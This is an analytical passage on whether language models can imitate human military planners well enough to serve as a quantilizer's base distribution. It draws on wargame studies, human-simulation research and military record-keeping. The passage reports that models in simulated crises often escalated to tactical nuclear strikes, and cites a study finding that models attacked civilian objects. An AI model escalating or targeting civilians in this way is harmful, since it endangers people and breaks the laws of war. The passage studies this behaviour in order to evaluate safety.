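*AI Arms and Influence* uses the often-cited figure of 95% for two different things. One is the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which starts with announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. The other is the share of games with "tactical nuclear use", meaning that at least one side reached level 450 or above.

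Level 450 is a tactical nuclear strike on a military target, but two of the levels above it are threats. At 850, a player targets the enemy's major cities and demands surrender, and at 950, it prepares the final strike and offers a last chance. A player who went straight to one of these levels without firing would still count as having used nuclear weapons. This apparently did not happen often, since the paper mentions only three cases of such threats before either side had fired.

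The published percentages for each model correspond to the following counts. Each model appeared 14 times, because it played both sides in the game against itself.

| Model | Nuclear signalling or above (125+) | Tactical strike or above (450+) | Threat to cities or above (850+) | All-out nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 11 | 4 | 1, by choice |
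| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 9 | 5 | 2, both by accident |

The game includes random accidents. Whenever a model chose an option at level 125 or above, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war by accident in two games, having chosen level 950 in one and level 725, a series of tactical strikes, in the other. Some footnotes in the paper say that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but the main text repeatedly says that it did not.

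Only the models' own choices matter when judging them as stand-ins for military planners, because the simulation produces the accidents. The models chose all-out nuclear war once in 42 appearances. The figures in the other columns may also be too high because of accidents, which could turn a threat at level 350 into a strike at level 450. At least one accident occurred in 18 of the 21 games.

The rate also depends heavily on whether we count games or decisions. The models made 658 choices (two players over 329 turns), 42 of them on the last turn of a game. Of the other 616, 28 were at level 450 or above, or about 4.5%, according to a table in the paper. The overall rate must be somewhat higher, because some of the most extreme choices came on last turns. So a model that picks such an option in roughly one decision out of twenty can still end up at that level in most of its games.

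A quantilizer that chose each move separately with q = 0.1 could raise the chance of extreme escalation per move from 4.5% to 45%. Quantilizing over whole campaigns normally gives a better guarantee, but it would not help much with this base distribution. If nearly every campaign in the distribution includes a nuclear strike, limiting expected harm to ten times the distribution's average gives no protection.

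### Rules and deadlines that reward escalation

The game's rules may account for some of this escalation. Each turn, the side that chose the higher option gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of 5 points wins the game outright. A concession therefore always loses ground unless the opponent concedes even more, and no rule allows a concession to lead to a settlement. Nuclear combat wears down both sides' forces, but all-out war counts as mutual destruction only if both sides choose it on the same turn.

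The results fit these incentives. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually held back, and it lost all four that it played against the other models. When it played itself in a scenario about alliances, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

The briefings also encourage escalation. The one for the alliance scenario tells the player that backing down will look like weakness and set off a cascade of defections. The one for the scenario about a feared first strike says that the side that hesitates "faces total annihilation" and that success requires decisive nuclear action. Gemini made the tournament's only deliberate choice of all-out war on the fourth turn of that scenario. A human player who believed the briefing might have done the same.

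But the rules cannot fully explain the models' choices, because the models responded to them differently. Given the same first-strike scenario, Claude noted that the intelligence it had received was only moderately reliable and opened by returning its forces to their starting positions. A real crisis will also have deadlines, frightened allies and alarming intelligence reports. A model that stands in for planners has to be accurate under such pressure, so a game that applies it is a reasonable test. However, the test lacks a comparison group of officials who played under the same rules.

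Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, an article for War on the Rocks, mainly object that Payne's wargames had no human players. They argue that wargames exist to study human judgement, and that a game played only by language models produces data about language models. They are right that Payne's results are not a forecast of how presidents would behave. However, anyone considering a language model as a stand-in for human planners needs data about both the model and the people it would replace. The Taiwan game provided both by comparing models with experts, but it did not include a nuclear option.

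They also suggest why models might escalate more than people would. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats, resolve and coercion, and far less has been published on how to end a nuclear war or accept a defeat. Governments also overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on adversaries believing their threats. Officials discuss their doubts in private, and those discussions probably do not reach the training data. Rivera and colleagues offer a similar hypothesis about the academic literature, but say it still needs testing.

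If this explanation is correct, a model that perfectly imitated what strategists publish would still be more warlike than the strategists themselves. Panda and Reddie recommend that strategists write more about restraint, partly so that models will learn from it. That could make the models less dangerous, but it would make them better imitators of planners only if the new writing reflected what planners actually decide.

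### How the instructions change the rate

Rivera and colleagues tested seven changes to their prompt on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.0, such as removing the nations' goals or their history with one another, or telling the models that the game was only a simulation. None of the changes made a significant difference to any model's average escalation score, but an operator who watched only that average would have missed a change in GPT-3.5's behavior. GPT-3.5 chose significantly fewer violent and nuclear actions when its nations had no goals, and possibly also when it was told that the game was a simulation.

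The difference in Payne's experiment is much larger. GPT-5.2 reached level 450 in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. Chance would rarely produce such a gap, but the scenarios with deadlines also had more alarming briefings, and Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effects of the deadlines and the briefings. He suspects that preference tuning made GPT-5.2 strongly reluctant to escalate unless the alternative is certain defeat, but nobody outside OpenAI can check this. The overall figure of nine in 14 is a poor estimate for either condition, and someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have thought it a cautious planner.

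Some of this sensitivity is appropriate, because human planners also take deadlines into account. But a prompt contains much more than a description of the situation. Each version of the prompt defines a different base distribution, with its own rate of nuclear strikes and density ratio to human planners, so someone has to choose which version to use.

With enough human data, developers could choose a mix of prompts that matches how often experts escalate. Suppose experts open fire in 20% of games, while a model does so in 5% of games under one prompt and 50% under another. Using the milder prompt for two-thirds of the drafts and the harsher one for the rest gives 20%. This matches the experts on only one option in one scenario, and the mixture might still be badly wrong about the other options. Nuclear use would be especially hard to calibrate, because even a large set of expert games would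 contain few examples or none.

Without such data, an operator would probably pick instructions that make the model look safe, which can work, at least by the usual measures. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, found that simple changes to the instructions substantially reduced escalation in a wargame. They take this as a reason not to rule out such models for national-security work. Their result is good evidence that a model's high escalation rate is not fixed.

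However, a model that escalates less because of an instruction is not necessarily a better imitator, and the cost bound may get worse. Suppose the instruction eliminates a group of violent plans that had 10% of the probability. If that 10% is spread proportionally over the remaining plans, each becomes about 11% more probable, which does little harm to the bound. If it all goes to one substitute, such as a cyberattack on the enemy's power grid that human planners would propose 1% of the time, the model proposes that attack 11% of the time. Its density ratio for the attack is then 11, but the operator may see only that the escalation score has fallen.

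An instruction, like a penalty in the proxy score, restrains only the harms that its writer had in mind. A measure of escalation can easily miss unlawful targeting, because it may rate a strike on a barracks and a strike on a hospital at the same level. *Red Lines and Grey Zones* (2025), a study of how language models choose targets in simulated conflicts, found that every model it tested sometimes attacked civilian objects, which the laws of war forbid. An operator who chose a prompt for its low rate of escalation would still need to check what the model attacks.

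## Do language models reproduce the spread of human choices?

A stand-in can match human planners' average score and still be nearly useless to a quantilizer, which needs a variety of plans to choose from. In the strait example, the human plans average about 64 on the proxy score. Suppose a stand-in writes some version of the blockade, which scores 63, in 95% of its drafts, and divides the other 5% among the remaining nine plans in the same proportions as people do. Its drafts average 63, so an operator who compared only averages would think it was an excellent imitation.

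With q = 0.1, a quantilizer raises the average score from 64 to 88.7 when it draws on the human planners, but only from 63 to 67 when it draws on the stand-in, because 72% of the stand-in's top tenth are still blockades. Blockades would fill half of that tenth even if every other plan outranked them, since other plans make up only 5% of the stand-in's drafts.

The limit on expected harm is also weaker, because the stand-in writes the blockade 9.5 times as often as people do, which makes k 9.5. If a blockade would cause a famine that the proxy score doesn't account for, a quantilizer drawing on the stand-in would cause that famine 72% of the time, while one drawing on human planners never would.

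The operator could compensate by being more selective. Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.0056 makes the stand-in's top plans the same as the human planners' top tenth, but requires 18 times as many drafts. It also relies on the rare 5% matching what people would write. If one draft in a thousand is a plan that no human would write, lowering q this far raises the worst-case chance of choosing one from 1% to 18%.

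### Temperature and disagreement

The obvious way to get more variety from a language model is to raise its sampling temperature, T. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, a lower one favours the most probable tokens, and a higher one makes the probabilities more even.

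Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 makes a token that was one ten-thousandth as probable as the most likely token one hundredth as probable. This happens at every position in the plan, including unit names, distances and the word "not". Two officers who disagree about a blockade usually disagree about a few things, such as how long the enemy can hold out, and the rest of each plan follows from those judgements. A higher temperature makes every token less predictable, whether or not officers would disagree about it.

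*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), a working draft by an independent researcher, looks for this difference in two games. In the first, players pick a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects the others to average 50 picks 33, one who expects them to pick 33 picks 22, and so on towards zero. Economists call the number of these reasoning steps a player's level. People reason at different levels, so their guesses spread out, with an average of about 37 in the original experiment.

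Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of models that anyone can download, on this game at five temperatures. Each model concentrated its guesses at one or two points. The largest answered 44.44, which is two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, at every temperature from 0.2 to 1.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.001. Changing the temperature has little effect when a model assigns nearly all the probability to one answer.

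In the second game, four players each receive 20 tokens in each of ten rounds. Each token put into a shared pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so giving raises the group's total but leaves the giver with less. People typically start by giving about half their tokens and then give less over time. In the data Teo used, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round. The models' average contributions rose over the rounds at every model size. Teo tried 360 combinations of model size, temperature, numerical precision, tuning and wording, and none reproduced the human distribution. Raising the temperature spread out the first-round contributions, but they still had a single peak.

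Pooling models with different settings worked better, raising a relative measure of spread from 0.109 for a single configuration to 0.179, compared with 0.200 for people. An operator might therefore do better to draw plans from several models than from one model at a high temperature. A wide spread alone doesn't show that the pool contains the right kinds of player, though, because players who misunderstand the game also increase the spread. A pool of models that mostly give more over time will also not reproduce the choices of people who give less over time.

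### Matching the group but not its members

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated a large human experiment using language models as the players. Each player was connected to neighbours in a network and chose in each round whether to cooperate with all of them or defect. If two neighbours both cooperated, each earned 7 points. If only one cooperated, the defector earned 10 and the cooperator got nothing. If both defected, neither got anything.

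Nine models produced very different levels of cooperation. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues continued with a version of Llama 4, whose average came closest to people's. Its agents' cooperation fell over the early rounds and then levelled off, as the human group's did. The table shows the share of rounds in which players cooperated, with the standard deviation across players in brackets. In the lattice, each player had about four neighbours, and in the uneven network between 2 and 16.

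| Network | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed neighbours | 0.37 (0.17) | 0.29 (0.07) |
| Uneven, fixed neighbours | 0.41 (0.16) | 0.31 (0.15) |
| Lattice, changing neighbours | 0.29 (0.21) | 0.24 (0.05) |
| Uneven, changing neighbours | 0.32 (0.21) | 0.36 (0.09) |

In three of the four settings, the model's agents varied less than half as much as people did. The exception was the uneven network with fixed neighbours, possibly because identical agents there faced different circumstances throughout. Variety that comes from different circumstances would not help a quantilizer, which gives every simulated planner the same crisis.

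Because the agents' choices vary less than people's, selecting the highest scorers could widen the gap between the two groups. Suppose a proxy score rewarded cooperation and both distributions on the fixed lattice were bell-shaped. The top tenth of people would cooperate in about 67% of rounds, and the top tenth of agents in about 41%. That gap of about 26 percentage points is more than three times the 8-point gap between the averages.

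Giving the agents different temperatures did not widen the distribution, and giving them three personas made little difference, much as pacifists and sociopaths chose alike in the Taiwan game. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random brought the distribution closer to people's in some settings and slightly further away in another. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also simulated, as a baseline, identical players who each cooperated with a probability equal to the average human rate. In two of the settings, these players matched the human distribution better than the language model did.

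The agents also followed different rules from people. People's willingness to cooperate depended on what their neighbours had just done and on their own last move. On the fixed lattice, agents that had just defected responded to their neighbours in the opposite way from people. For agents that had just cooperated, the probability of cooperating again typically differed from people's by about 0.4. If the averages agree while the rules differ, there is little reason to expect the averages to keep agreeing in the changing situations a planner always faces.

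### What preference tuning does to variety

Preference tuning probably causes some of this narrowing, because it raises a plan's probability exponentially with its score. Suppose the pretrained model writes three plans with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If raters score the first plan 3β above the others, where β is the weight of the KL penalty, the tuned model writes it 97% of the time. When β is small, even a slight average preference among raters can have this effect.

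If they prefer the third plan by the same margin, the probabilities become 21%, 10% and 69%, although the pretrained model wrote the third plan only 10% of the time. Raising the temperature can't undo this shift, even if an operator could apply it to whole plans instead of tokens, because it brings the probabilities closer together without changing their order. The third plan remains the most probable of the three, so its probability can't fall below one-third.

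The evidence on how much this happens in practice is mixed. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues cite work by Slocum and others in which tuning compressed varied preferences into a narrower set of likely behaviours. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, asked people and GPT-4o-mini, a tuned model, to rate the morality of short scenarios. The model's ratings varied far less than people's. Ratings of someone who pays off debts before buying things for himself had a standard deviation of 1.46 among people and 0.14 for the model. For someone who takes in a sick sister's five children, the figures were 1.17 and 0.04. Without a pretrained version of the same model to compare, we can't tell how much of the narrowing came from tuning.

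Teo compared pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of the same models. In this game, tuning made them contribute more in the first round but had no detectable effect on the spread of those contributions. However, a contribution is a single number, and tuning has many more chances to shift a plan of a thousand tokens towards whatever raters find familiar. A developer with both versions of a model could measure the effect on plans by having each write a few hundred for one crisis and asking officers to sort them into distinct courses of action.

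*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska et al., 2026) cites six studies that found less variance in language models' answers than in people's. It also lists methods researchers use to make the answers more human, including combining the results of several prompts and fine-tuning on human data. Another is distributional prompting, in which researchers ask the model what share of people would give each answer, instead of asking it to answer as one of them. A program can then draw answers in those proportions.

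This looks promising for planning, because a model that always recommends a blockade may still predict correctly that most officers would not. An operator could ask it for ten distinct courses of action and the share of staffs that would propose each, then have it write out plans in those proportions. But the shares are predictions about people, so somebody would have to check them. Hullman and colleagues argue that all such repairs need checking, because they can bring a model's answers closer to people's without showing that the match is close enough.

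### Answers that vary too easily

Free-text answers from language models can look widely varied. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) gave five models a version of the Taiwan Strait wargame and asked each to recommend a course of action in its own words. For each model, they collected 20 answers to the same prompt, compared every pair, and repeated this 20 times.

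Shrivastava and colleagues measure inconsistency with a score that uses another language model to compare the meanings of the words in two texts. The score is 0 for identical texts and about 1 for unrelated ones. To calibrate it, they altered ordinary texts. The average score was 0.08 after swapping in synonyms, 0.17 after rearranging sentences, and 0.37 after changing the meaning. They took 0.25 as a cautious threshold for a difference in meaning. At the default temperature of 1, no pair of answers from any model counted as consistent. Even at a temperature of 0.2, answers from the four OpenAI models varied more than texts with the same meaning should.

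Shrivastava and colleagues consider this dangerous because commanders who rely on such a model could get unpredictable advice. We want a base distribution to give different answers to the same question, as long as they vary the way officers' answers do. The study had no human answers for comparison, but two of its results suggest that much of the variation is unlike the variation among officers.

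Rewording a prompt can change a model's answer. Shrivastava and colleagues wrote 20 versions of the briefing with the same meaning and set the temperature to zero, so that each model gave its most probable continuation. The answers still differed, by about as much as answers to one fixed prompt at a temperature of 0.2. An officer's plan should not depend on differences in wording that leave the meaning unchanged. Larger changes, such as a different crisis or a different role for the model, produced more variation, though some of that may have been appropriate.

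Second, the answers may differ mostly in their details. In one pair of GPT-4 answers with a score of 0.73, one recommends talks through the United Nations, stronger precautions for the task force and the withdrawal of the damaged destroyer. The other recommends a closed session of the UN Security Council, a hotline, $200 million to speed up automated defences, and flares or sound cannons against the militia. Hardly any details match, but both are restrained responses that begin with diplomacy, and an expert might well call them two versions of one plan. A quantilizer choosing from a thousand such drafts would mostly be choosing between details. We also can't tell from the score whether any of the 20 answers recommended opening fire.

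### Centaur

The best case for the other side is a model trained directly on human choices. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of the general model Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) fine-tuned on transcripts of 160 psychological experiments. The transcripts contain more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. Centaur learned to predict only the participants' choices, not the rest of the text.

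Imitation training pushes a model towards the spread of human choices. If people divide evenly between two options and a model gives one of them a 95% probability, its average loss is 1.52, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives each option 50%. Preference tuning discourages excessive certainty only by keeping the model close to the pretrained one.

Binz and colleagues held back data from a tenth of the participants for testing, and also tested Centaur on experiments unlike those in its training data. The table shows the average loss per response, where lower is better. Psychologists built each specialized model for a particular kind of task.

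| Test | Centaur | Llama 3.1 | Specialized models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a new domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A loss of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave the participant's actual choice a probability of about 64%, against 56% for Llama.

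Binz and colleagues also let Centaur play by itself, feeding its own choices back into the prompt. In a game about exploring two uncertain options, its scores had a mean of 54.1 and a standard deviation of 2.89, compared with 52.8 and 2.90 for people. In another game, some people repeat choices that were rewarded, some plan ahead, and some mix the two. Centaur's runs included all three types. Teo could not get this kind of variety by adjusting the temperature, but Centaur's results make it hard to argue that language models are incapable of it.

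The critics' most relevant objection is that Centaur predicts people better than it imitates them. If a player chooses one option 50 times and then the other 50 times, the rule "same as last time" predicts every move after the first except one, but a program that plays by this rule never switches. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur on a similar game, in which the better of two options becomes the worse one halfway through. Centaur predicted a simulated learner's moves better than Llama did. But when the models played by themselves, Llama adapted more like the learner, and some of Centaur's runs never switched.

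Namazova and colleagues also used the exploration game in which Binz and colleagues had found a close match. People explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn, but Centaur did not reproduce that effect in this test. Both results can be right, because runs can reach human-like total scores without human-like choices at each point. In a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur made far more errors than people. A stand-in writing a plan builds on its own earlier text, so how it performs when playing alone matters more than how well it predicts another player's next move.

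*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) tested whether Centaur's predictions depend on the task instructions. For four tasks on which Centaur did best, Liu and Ding either deleted the instructions or replaced them with an instruction always to choose the letter J. Centaur's predictions got worse but still beat those of the specialized models on all four tasks, whereas a model that followed the new instruction would have done badly. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on statistical patterns in the record of choices, although they don't consider the general approach invalid.

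That record still showed each participant's earlier choices and rewards, so Centaur could have inferred much of the task without the instructions, and continuing the participant's pattern was a sensible way to predict. The result is still worrying for a planner, because a new crisis comes with a briefing and orders but no such record of the staff's earlier choices. A model standing in for the staff would have to rely entirely on the briefing and orders, which correspond to the instructions that Centaur could largely do without.

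Language models also handle small changes of wording poorly. Schröder and colleagues changed the meaning of scenarios while keeping most of the words the same. People mildly approved of closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito, with an average rating of 1.22, but GPT-4o-mini rated it −3.28, almost as bad as doing it to an elderly neighbour. They report that Centaur's answers also diverged notably from people's on reworded items. The military orders "hold fire unless fired upon" and "hold fire even if fired upon" are worded about as similarly as these scenarios, but their consequences differ much more.

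*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes two projects by other developers that extend the approach. One trained a model, Socrates, on large social surveys that include details about each respondent. The other had a language model write small psychological models as computer code, and matched or exceeded Centaur without fine-tuning. Centaur succeeded with data on millions of simple choices by volunteers, whereas the Taiwan study had 48 teams of experts.

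### Calibrating against a smaller human sample

Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways to justify using simulated people. In the more common one, researchers show that a model agrees with people in some experiments and then trust it in similar ones. The paper describes a replication of 156 studies in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But the models also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none, which makes the agreement much less impressive.

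The alternative is statistical calibration, which collects human answers for some cases and uses them to correct the model's answers for many more. One version, prediction-powered inference, estimates an average as follows:

estimate = H − λ(M₁ − M₂)

Here H is the human average, M₁ is the model's average on the same cases, M₂ is its average on a much larger set of cases, and λ is a weight. Suppose 50 expert teams each play a different version of a crisis, and 20% of them open fire. A model opens fire in 30% of those versions and in 34% of 5,000 others. With λ = 1, the estimate for experts over all versions is 20 − (30 − 34) = 24%. The subtraction cancels out the model's tendency to open fire too often and leaves the 4-point difference, which indicates that the 50 versions were milder than average. If the model predicts people badly, λ should be close to zero, so the estimate relies almost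 entirely on the human data.

The method requires the cases with human answers to be representative of the larger set. Its gains so far have been modest. Hullman and colleagues cite a study of moral dilemmas that added 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones. The combination was at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions. At the same rate, adding simulated answers to those of 48 expert teams would give the precision of about 54 teams.

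This is because n human answers, combined with unlimited simulated answers and the best λ, are as informative as n/(1 − ρ²) human answers alone. Here ρ is the correlation between the model's answers and people's. The gain in the moral dilemmas corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. Doubling the effective size of the human sample would take a correlation of 0.71.

Calibration improves an estimate of what people do, but a quantilizer needs actual drafts to choose from. An operator could use the estimated frequencies to discard some of the plans that the stand-in overproduces. In the strait example, keeping one in 171 blockade drafts and all the other drafts would reduce blockades from 95% to 10% of the total. About 5,600 of 100,000 drafts would remain, which is acceptable when drafts take little compute to produce.

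The expert frequencies would be rough estimates. If 5 of 48 expert teams chose a blockade, the 95% interval for the true share would run from about 3% to 23%, so the thinned drafts could still contain three times as many blockades as they should. Like mixing prompts to match experts, thinning can't calibrate rare plans without far more human examples and corrects only what somebody thought to count.

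Simulated subjects are easier to justify when the conclusions are later tested on people. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), Centaur supplied 25 synthetic participants for each of the experiments used to develop psychological theories, and ten held-out human experiments then tested the theories. If Centaur's simulated choices are misleading, the researchers lose some time. A military staff could similarly use a model of human planners to suggest options that officers then develop themselves, but the officers would be the source of the plans.

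Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers with enough human data to measure a model's errors would be just as happy with the human data alone. Psychologists often would be, but an AI planner facing a new crisis uses a model that imitates human planners because it has no human plans for that crisis. It must therefore assume that the model's errors in the new crisis resemble those measured in earlier exercises. Drawing the exercises at random from a defined list of scenarios would support that assumption for other scenarios on the list, but not for a crisis that isn't on it.

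## What records of military planning could a model learn from?

Armed forces write a great deal, but few of their documents record both a situation and the decision planners made in it. A model that imitates planners has to learn from such pairs. People outside the armed forces can read only a small part of all this writing.

### War plans and exercise orders

Operational plans are the existing records closest to what a base distribution should contain. *Defense Analysis* (2023), a review of military wargaming by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes an operational plan as complete and detailed, with all its annexes and a timetable for deploying forces. The 11 US combatant commands, which direct forces in a region or a function such as transport, write these plans for their own areas of responsibility.

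The number of plans is secret. Suppose each of the 11 commands has ten plans, has written five versions of each, and kept the three courses of action it considered for each version. The archive would then hold 1,650 courses of action, but only 15 for any one situation. Those 15 would not be independent, because a staff usually starts from the previous version.

Old plans reach the public slowly and selectively. American documents normally lose their classification after 25 years, but agencies can exempt war plans that are still in effect and any parts of older plans that current plans still use. Historians can read War Plan Orange, the US Navy's plan for a war with Japan, which was written for fleets that no longer exist. The exemption biases the public record towards ideas that planners have abandoned.

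Access to records might improve a little. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports on a memo that attributes dysfunction in the department to outdated classification and declassification procedures. Faster reviews could release more historical records, but presumably not plans still in force.

Exercises produce orders much more often than real operations do. Roughly ten US Army brigades a year train at the National Training Center in California, where each staff writes orders for several battles against the same resident opposing force. Twenty years of exercises would give orders from about 200 brigades in fairly similar situations, which would help estimate how much staffs differ. The Army controls these files. The files also leave out the decisions with the greatest potential for harm, because the organizers decide beforehand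 that the war has begun and which weapons are allowed.

### Student plans

Staff colleges come closest to giving many staffs the same planning problem. The US Army's Command and General Staff College takes about a thousand officers a year for its main resident course and divides them into groups of around sixteen. If every group writes a plan for the same exercise, one class produces more than 60 plans. The Taiwan Strait study had 48 teams.

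Twenty classes would produce about 1,200 plans if the college reused the scenario and kept the files. However, students in one class hear the same lectures and read the same edition of the manual, so their plans are likely to be similar. If each class produces m plans, and plans from the same class have correlation ρ, then n plans carry about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. For m = 60 and ρ = 0.2, the 1,200 plans carry about as much information as 94 independent plans.

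Students' theses are often public, but their group plans mostly stay with the college. The students are mid-career officers graded by their instructors, so their plans probably follow doctrine more closely than a commander's would. Nobody suffers if a plan is bad, either. Still, the college looks like the best place to start for a developer with government help. It could give several hundred officers the same crisis every year at little extra cost, and it could choose the crises for which a density ratio is most needed.

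### Wargame logs

Wargames record decisions under pressure from an opponent, and the Pentagon holds many of them. GAO asked 42 defence organizations what they spent on wargames in fiscal years 2017 to 2021, and the 35 that gave figures reported at least $279 million. Nobody had a total count of games, but most awards from the Pentagon's Wargaming Incentive Fund are between $200,000 and $500,000. If each game cost that much, $279 million would have paid for roughly 560 to 1,400 games. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the cost of a typical government game at hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, so the real number could be smaller.

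A wargame with many participants can still provide little training data. The Navy logistics wargame that GAO's auditors watched in May 2022 had over 200 participants from more than 40 organizations, but they were working through one shared problem, so a developer would get roughly one sequence of decisions from it. Games also differ in their scenarios, rules and available actions, so a thousand games might contain only a few cases in which two groups of officers faced the same choice.

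The people who run a wargame write down the players' moves, but it is less clear which records survive for others to use. GAO describes wargame data as the final reports, sometimes with extra material such as data on each side's forces and a contact for questions. A final report explains what the organizers learned, but a model would need the players' briefing and moves.

The Joint Staff maintains a central repository of wargames, which grew out of an order in 2015, but its managers told the auditors that it is incomplete. Most organizations do not have to contribute, since only games paid for by the incentive fund must go in. Some wargaming officials in the services had never heard of the repository, and others thought nobody maintained it any more. It cannot hold games classified above secret. The Army, the Navy and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs spy satellites, have set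 up or are building their own systems, and the links between systems were unfinished. According to GAO, some results are never recorded.

GAO recommended a department-wide approach with common standards for reporting wargame data. The Pentagon agreed and funded a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre. As of December 2025, GAO still listed the recommendation as open and had received no update on the study.

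The games have biases that better filing would not remove. Officials told GAO that a sponsor or contractor can design a game to reach a predetermined conclusion, and one command suspected an aerospace company of using a game to promote systems it was selling. Qualified people to play the adversary are also hard to find, so a model trained on these logs would learn how American officers respond to opponents who may have been played by unqualified people.

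Outsiders see even less because wargames are usually classified. The Marine Corps has planned to publish unclassified versions of its service-level reports within 90 days of each game. If those reports leave out the moves, they will be less useful to developers than to historians.

### Histories and datasets of crises

Declassified histories sometimes include options that officials considered and rejected, which other records leave out. The best-known case is the Cuban missile crisis, because President Kennedy secretly taped many of the meetings. A developer could use the tapes to follow a group of advisers as it moved from air strikes towards a blockade. But they cover only one group in one crisis, and few governments record themselves so thoroughly.

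Political scientists have built datasets that cover many more cases, and anyone can download them. The International Crisis Behavior project covers about 500 crises since the end of the First World War and has just over a thousand entries, each for one state in one crisis. It records what triggered the crisis, the state's main response and how the crisis ended. A widely used version of the Correlates of War data lists 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007, and a companion dataset includes more than 2,000 lesser disputes in which states threatened or used force.

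These numbers are large only because the descriptions are short. One category in the crisis data, non-violent military action, includes both mobilizing reserves and moving a fleet, but a planner has to specify which reserves and which fleet. Many of the entries are also not independent, because they describe two sides of the same crisis or later rounds of the same dispute.

The datasets could still be used to check how often a stand-in chooses extreme measures. No state has used a nuclear weapon in a crisis since 1945. If a hundred of the crises since then put a nuclear-armed state under serious pressure, the 95% upper limit on the rate of nuclear use would be about 3% per crisis. By comparison, each of the three language models in Kenneth Payne's simulated crises reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike in most of its games.

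That comparison is limited because the datasets record what governments did, not what their staffs proposed. During the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, American military plans assumed early use of nuclear weapons against the Chinese mainland. President Eisenhower would not approve their use at the outset, and the crisis ended without it. A dataset of actions therefore reflects the president's restraint, while H, the distribution of plans that a staff would write, includes plans for nuclear strikes.

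### What 48 teams can teach a model

Even perfectly kept records cover only a small fraction of the possible plans. In the Taiwan Strait game, the 21 options can be combined in 2,097,152 ways, or about 43,700 for each of the 48 expert teams. A campaign plan contains far more than 21 decisions.

People avoid most of those combinations, so the count exaggerates the difficulty. A standard estimate due to I. J. Good and Alan Turing is more informative. It estimates the probability that the next team will choose a new combination as the share of past teams whose combination no other team chose. If that were true of 40 of the 48 teams, the estimate would be 83%, and most of the human distribution would lie on plans that the record doesn't contain.

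A model can fill this gap only by assuming some structure. If the 21 choices were independent, a developer would need to estimate only 21 frequencies. Accounting for how each pair of choices might go together or exclude each other adds 210 numbers, for a total of 231, and the data for fitting them are 1,008 ticked or empty boxes, 21 for each of 48 teams. A developer would start from a language model because it already contains much richer assumptions about which actions belong together. But those assumptions come from the public writing it was trained to predict, and 48 teams are too few to correct them.

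### Plans without outcomes

A developer could not learn how harmful the recorded plans are by collecting more records, because governments never carry out most of their plans. If a government carries out one plan in fifty, a file of 500 plans comes with only ten outcomes. Even if none of the ten ended in disaster, the true rate of disaster could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The sample may also be biased, because leaders may have picked those ten for looking less dangerous than the rest.

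The cost bound requires human plans to be mostly harmless. The usual reason for believing they are is that people have been planning for a long time without catastrophe. Military planners have such a record for routine operations, but almost none for war between nuclear powers.

Old plans were also written for old weapons. A staff that expected bombers to take hours to arrive could plan to recall them, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile. A developer could discard every plan written before drones and cyber operations became common, but that would leave only the most secret part of the archive. A model trained on the older plans may learn restraints that came from the limits of forces at the time, and it may drop those restraints when the prompt describes modern forces.

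Published doctrine, which the Army's TRACLM learned from, is current and plentiful, but it describes what a staff should do. Planners are supposed to develop several distinct courses of action and compare them fairly. A tired staff whose commander has already made up his mind may instead write one serious option and two meant to be rejected. A model trained only on manuals would miss this practice, while one trained on staff files might mistake the two rejected options for serious plans.

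### Training on classified data

The useful records are mostly secret, so the Pentagon is best placed to train a model on them to imitate military planners. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments in which AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. OODA Loop's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* reproduces the opening of that article. Commercial models were already used to answer questions in classified settings, but they were not trained on the material they processed there.

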